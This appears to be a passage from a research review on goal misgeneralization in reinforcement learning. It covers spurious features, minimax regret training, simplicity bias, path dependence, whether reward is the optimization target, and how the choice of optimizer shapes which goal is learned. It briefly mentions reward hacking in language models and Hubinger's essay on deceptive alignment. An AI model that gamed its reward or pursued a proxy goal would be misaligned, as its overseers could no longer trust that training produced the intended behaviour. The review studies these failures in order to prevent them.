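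Cruz and colleagues measured how easily the model could detect each feature. They trained a classifier to recognise the feature and calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Features that are easier to detect need fewer bits. They then tested the fine-tuned models on prompts that had only one of the two features. When training gave no evidence against the spurious feature, models got more reward on these prompts if the target feature was relatively easy to detect.

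Evidence against the spurious feature helped, but the amount needed varied widely by target. With the easiest target, models did well on prompts with only the spurious feature even when the training data contained no such prompts. With three harder targets, such prompts had to make up about 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

Models sometimes learned to ignore the wrong feature without learning to use the right one. On most tasks, they still did poorly when the target appeared alone, which never happened in training. With the hardest target and many counterexamples, reward fell even on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so their results only cover runs where fine-tuning broadly worked.

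The network had this bias before PPO changed any weights. This suggests that the choice of starting model can influence which goal an agent learns through reinforcement learning, whatever the optimizer.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers can also train the agent in situations where the goals differ, so that the reward favors one of them. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels did this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what to do when such levels are much rarer and nobody knows in advance which they are.

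Let $V(\pi,\ell)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$, and $V^*(\ell)$ the best achievable return there. The difference between them is the policy's regret on that level. Ordinary training maximises the average of $V$ over the training levels, whereas minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\ell \big[V^*(\ell) - V(\pi,\ell)\big].$$

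Suppose a mouse looks for cheese that is in the top-left corner of the maze in 99% of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this policy, even though it may fail completely once the cheese is usually elsewhere.

Minimax regret rules this out because regret on a rare level counts as much as regret on a common one. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret. A policy within 0.01 of this optimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

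In practice, an adversary has to find the levels with high regret. The experiments tested two methods that store such levels and train the agent on them again. One of these, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. The experiments used three gridworlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy (the unintended goal) call for different behaviour.

With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the cheese instead of the corner only when the cheese was outside the corner in at least about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods taught it to do so when the share was 1%, and some succeeded with a smaller share. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed the cheese to be off the dish in only about 1% of levels. ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three gridworlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one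 level in 100,000, but only when a graph algorithm supplied the exact best return.

Without that help, ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return on each level from the agent's highest score so far. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely scored well by chance on the levels that mattered, so ACCEL underestimated the regret on those levels and did worse than ordinary training. The approach also depends on the reward being correct on unusual levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to have made a mistake.

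All these agents learned with PPO. The experiments changed the objective and the training levels, so they show that better data can overcome a bias towards the corner, but not whether another optimizer would have had that bias. In the dish maze, much longer training made the ordinary method slightly more robust. An optimizer that learns faster might indirectly help an agent avoid the wrong goal in the same way, by getting closer to the best return before training ends.

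### Do simpler goals take up more room?

One theory is that when two goals really do earn the same reward, training favours the simpler one because more parameter settings produce it. In a network with three parameters, for example, the solutions for a simple policy that fixes only one parameter form a surface, while those for a complex policy that fixes two form a line. If regret grows with the square of the distance from a solution, the volume of parameter space with regret below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ around the surface and to $\epsilon$ around the line. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the region around the surface is about 100 times larger, so a search is more likely to end up there.

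Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend a statistical version of this idea to reinforcement learning. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the parameters a weight based on how well it would have done. After $n$ episodes, the total weight of the region around a policy with regret $G$ is roughly $e^{-F}$, where

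$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n.$$

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures a policy's complexity. It is 1/2 for the surface and 1 for the line, so with equal regret and 10,000 episodes, the surface gets 100 times the weight of the line. A simpler policy can also have more weight for a time despite a lower return. For example, a policy with regret 0.01 and $\lambda = 10$ outweighs a policy with zero regret and $\lambda = 50$ until about 43,000 episodes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this could be dangerous if a simplistic substitute for human values fits the training data almost as well as the values themselves.

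Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an agent looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, taking the cheese on the way if it could, and eventually it went straight to the cheese. Its regret fell in steps, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose at the same points.

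The best objection is that a Bayesian learner weighs all parameters at once, whereas an optimizer follows a single path and may never reach the largest region. The volumes depend on the network and the task, not on the optimizer, yet optimizers seem to differ in how strongly they favour simple solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on small classifiers. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible. Simplicity also can't explain why some agents in the maze relied on red and others on green, unless one channel was simpler for some seeds than for others.

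### Does early learning fix the goal?

A rival theory is path dependence, which holds that the order of learning determines the result. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger contrasts high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, repeated training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the steps each run takes. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

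He cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes behave quite differently on new tasks, and reinforcement learning results are known to vary between random seeds. But networks that learn arithmetic may behave erratically for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence. His example was classifiers trained on shapes whose colour also predicts the label, which he said always generalise by colour, though the maze agents were less consistent.

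A plausible mechanism for high path dependence is that the first useful feature an agent learns leaves little pressure to learn others. Suppose an agent already uses colour to choose the right object 99% of the time. The policy gradient is small when a choice is nearly certain, so the agent gets very little training signal to learn shape.

Early behaviour does not always last. The agent trained by Elliott and colleagues stopped heading for the corner. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It first learned to chop almost all of them, which left it with almost no reward for a long time, and later learned to leave most of them standing. But in both cases the early behaviour eventually reduced the agent's reward. If two goals earn exactly the same reward, the reward does not push the agent to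 switch from one to the other.

The variation between seeds in the maze is consistent with path dependence but does not prove it, because the starting weights could fix the preference before learning begins. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests a better test: pausing training to see whether the half-trained agent's behavior predicts the final agent's. An experimenter could offer each maze agent a red and a green line after 1 million steps and compare its choice with the one it makes after 10 million. A commenter on that essay objects that there is probably no general answer, since some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not.

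### Reward as reinforcement

Both theories treat a goal as something training selects. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the related assumption that an agent trained on reward will want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues that we should not expect policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO to produce one, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

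In the policy gradient formula, reward multiplies the change to the weights, and the policy need not receive it as an input. When the CoinRun agent reached a coin, the update strengthened both the tendency to approach the coin and the tendency to move right.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that supports this view. It had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had learned to imitate, so it kept following the bot even though its inputs included its past reward, which became more and more negative.

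The strongest objection concerns the argument's scope. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by using a model to predict each option's reward and choosing the highest aims at reward, at least as the model predicts it. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without such a model. Critics also cite reward hacking in language models as evidence that these models pursue reward. But updates that strengthen whatever scored well would also produce hacking, so hacking alone does not show that the models pursue reward.

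Turner's argument leaves open which of the strengthened behaviours ends up controlling the agent. An optimizer could affect which one does by strengthening some behaviours more than others.

### Changing only the optimizer

No published experiment seems to have trained reinforcement learning agents that differ only in their optimizer and then measured which goal they learned. Langosco and colleagues used Adam in every experiment. Ruan and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on household tasks, but they measured how often the agents succeeded. The closest tests come from supervised learning.

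*To Use or not to Use Muon* trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so either feature was enough to classify the training images. In the test images, the pixel indicated a different digit from the one in the picture. Networks trained with SGD ended up following the digit more often than the pixel, while those trained with Muon on the same data followed the pixel more often.

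The paper's theory for simple linear networks suggests why. Gradient descent takes time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a pattern of strength $s$, whereas a simplified Muon takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$ and so learns weak patterns first. If one pattern is nine times as strong as another, gradient descent learns it in a ninth of the time, but the simplified Muon takes three times as long. A faint pixel is a weak pattern, so SGD mostly learns it later. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the advantage reversed, and networks trained with Muon became better than those trained with SGD at recognising digits without it. The optimizer influenced which feature the network used, but the direction of the effect depended on the data.

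In a further experiment, a linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both learned those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the combinations it had never seen, because it had learned one shared representation of the numbers, whereas the network trained with the simplified Muon had memorised each pairing separately.

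These networks learned from fixed datasets, so the results may not carry over to agents that collect their own experience.
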